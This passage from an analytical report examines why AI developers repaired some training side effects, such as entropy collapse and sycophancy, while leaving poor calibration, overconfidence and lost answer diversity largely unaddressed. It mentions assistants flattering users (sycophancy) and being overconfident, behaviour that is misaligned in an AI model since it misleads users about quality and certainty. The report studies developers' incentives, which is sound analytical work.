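Outside tests of the models are a partial check for repairs that companies didn't announce. If a company had fixed calibration, its assistant should do well on these tests, but the commercial models of late 2025 didn't. GPT-5.2 still showed the ownership bias, and the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested were still overconfident when errors carried a heavy penalty. On diversity, Karpathy said in October 2025 that models were still collapsed, and gave ChatGPT's tiny stock of jokes as an example. Any remedies developers had tried by then hadn't solved these problems. This evidence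 predates the models of September 2026, which could behave differently.

Ensembles leave no such trace, because an assistant trained on the penalised mean of five reward models would read much like one trained on a single good reward model. Developers could therefore be using ensembles without reporting it. Lambert does not mention reward ensembles when he outlines the recipes of two open-weight models from early 2026, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, but he gives little more than the order of the training stages and would probably have left out ensembles even if they were used.

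### Explanations that occur together

Nine cases are too few to separate these explanations, because several tend to apply to the same case. Losses of calibration and ordinary diversity are both hard to see in one answer, do not affect competitive scores, have remedies that may reduce quality, and never caused a scandal that was attributed to them. Any one of these factors, or all of them together, could explain why developers did so little.

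The most informative comparison is between entropy collapse in reasoning training and lost diversity in ordinary answers. Both happen when a model concentrates probability on fewer outputs, and neither can be seen in a single answer. Developers trained against entropy collapse, which was lowering mathematics scores, but made little visible effort to fix the loss of diversity. This supports the explanation that developers act on problems that lower scores. But entropy collapse was also interfering with training itself, and Clip-Higher, the fix for it, was easy to adopt because it changes only one number. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

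Sycophancy and poor calibration are also similar side effects. Raters tend to like both flattery and confidence, and neither lowers the usual scores. OpenAI acted on sycophancy, which had caused a public failure. Sycophancy is easier to see than poor calibration, and users could only complain about flattery they had noticed.

The choice of cases also biases the comparison. Most of the documented repairs come from OpenAI, so they may reflect one company's habits, and the table can't include side effects that a developer fixed without telling anyone. We would learn more from future changes than from comparing these nine cases further. If the main benchmarks began to deduct points for errors and developers then reported rewarding accurate confidence in training, that would support the explanation based on scores. If the remedies became much cheaper and still no developer adopted them, cost would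 look less important.
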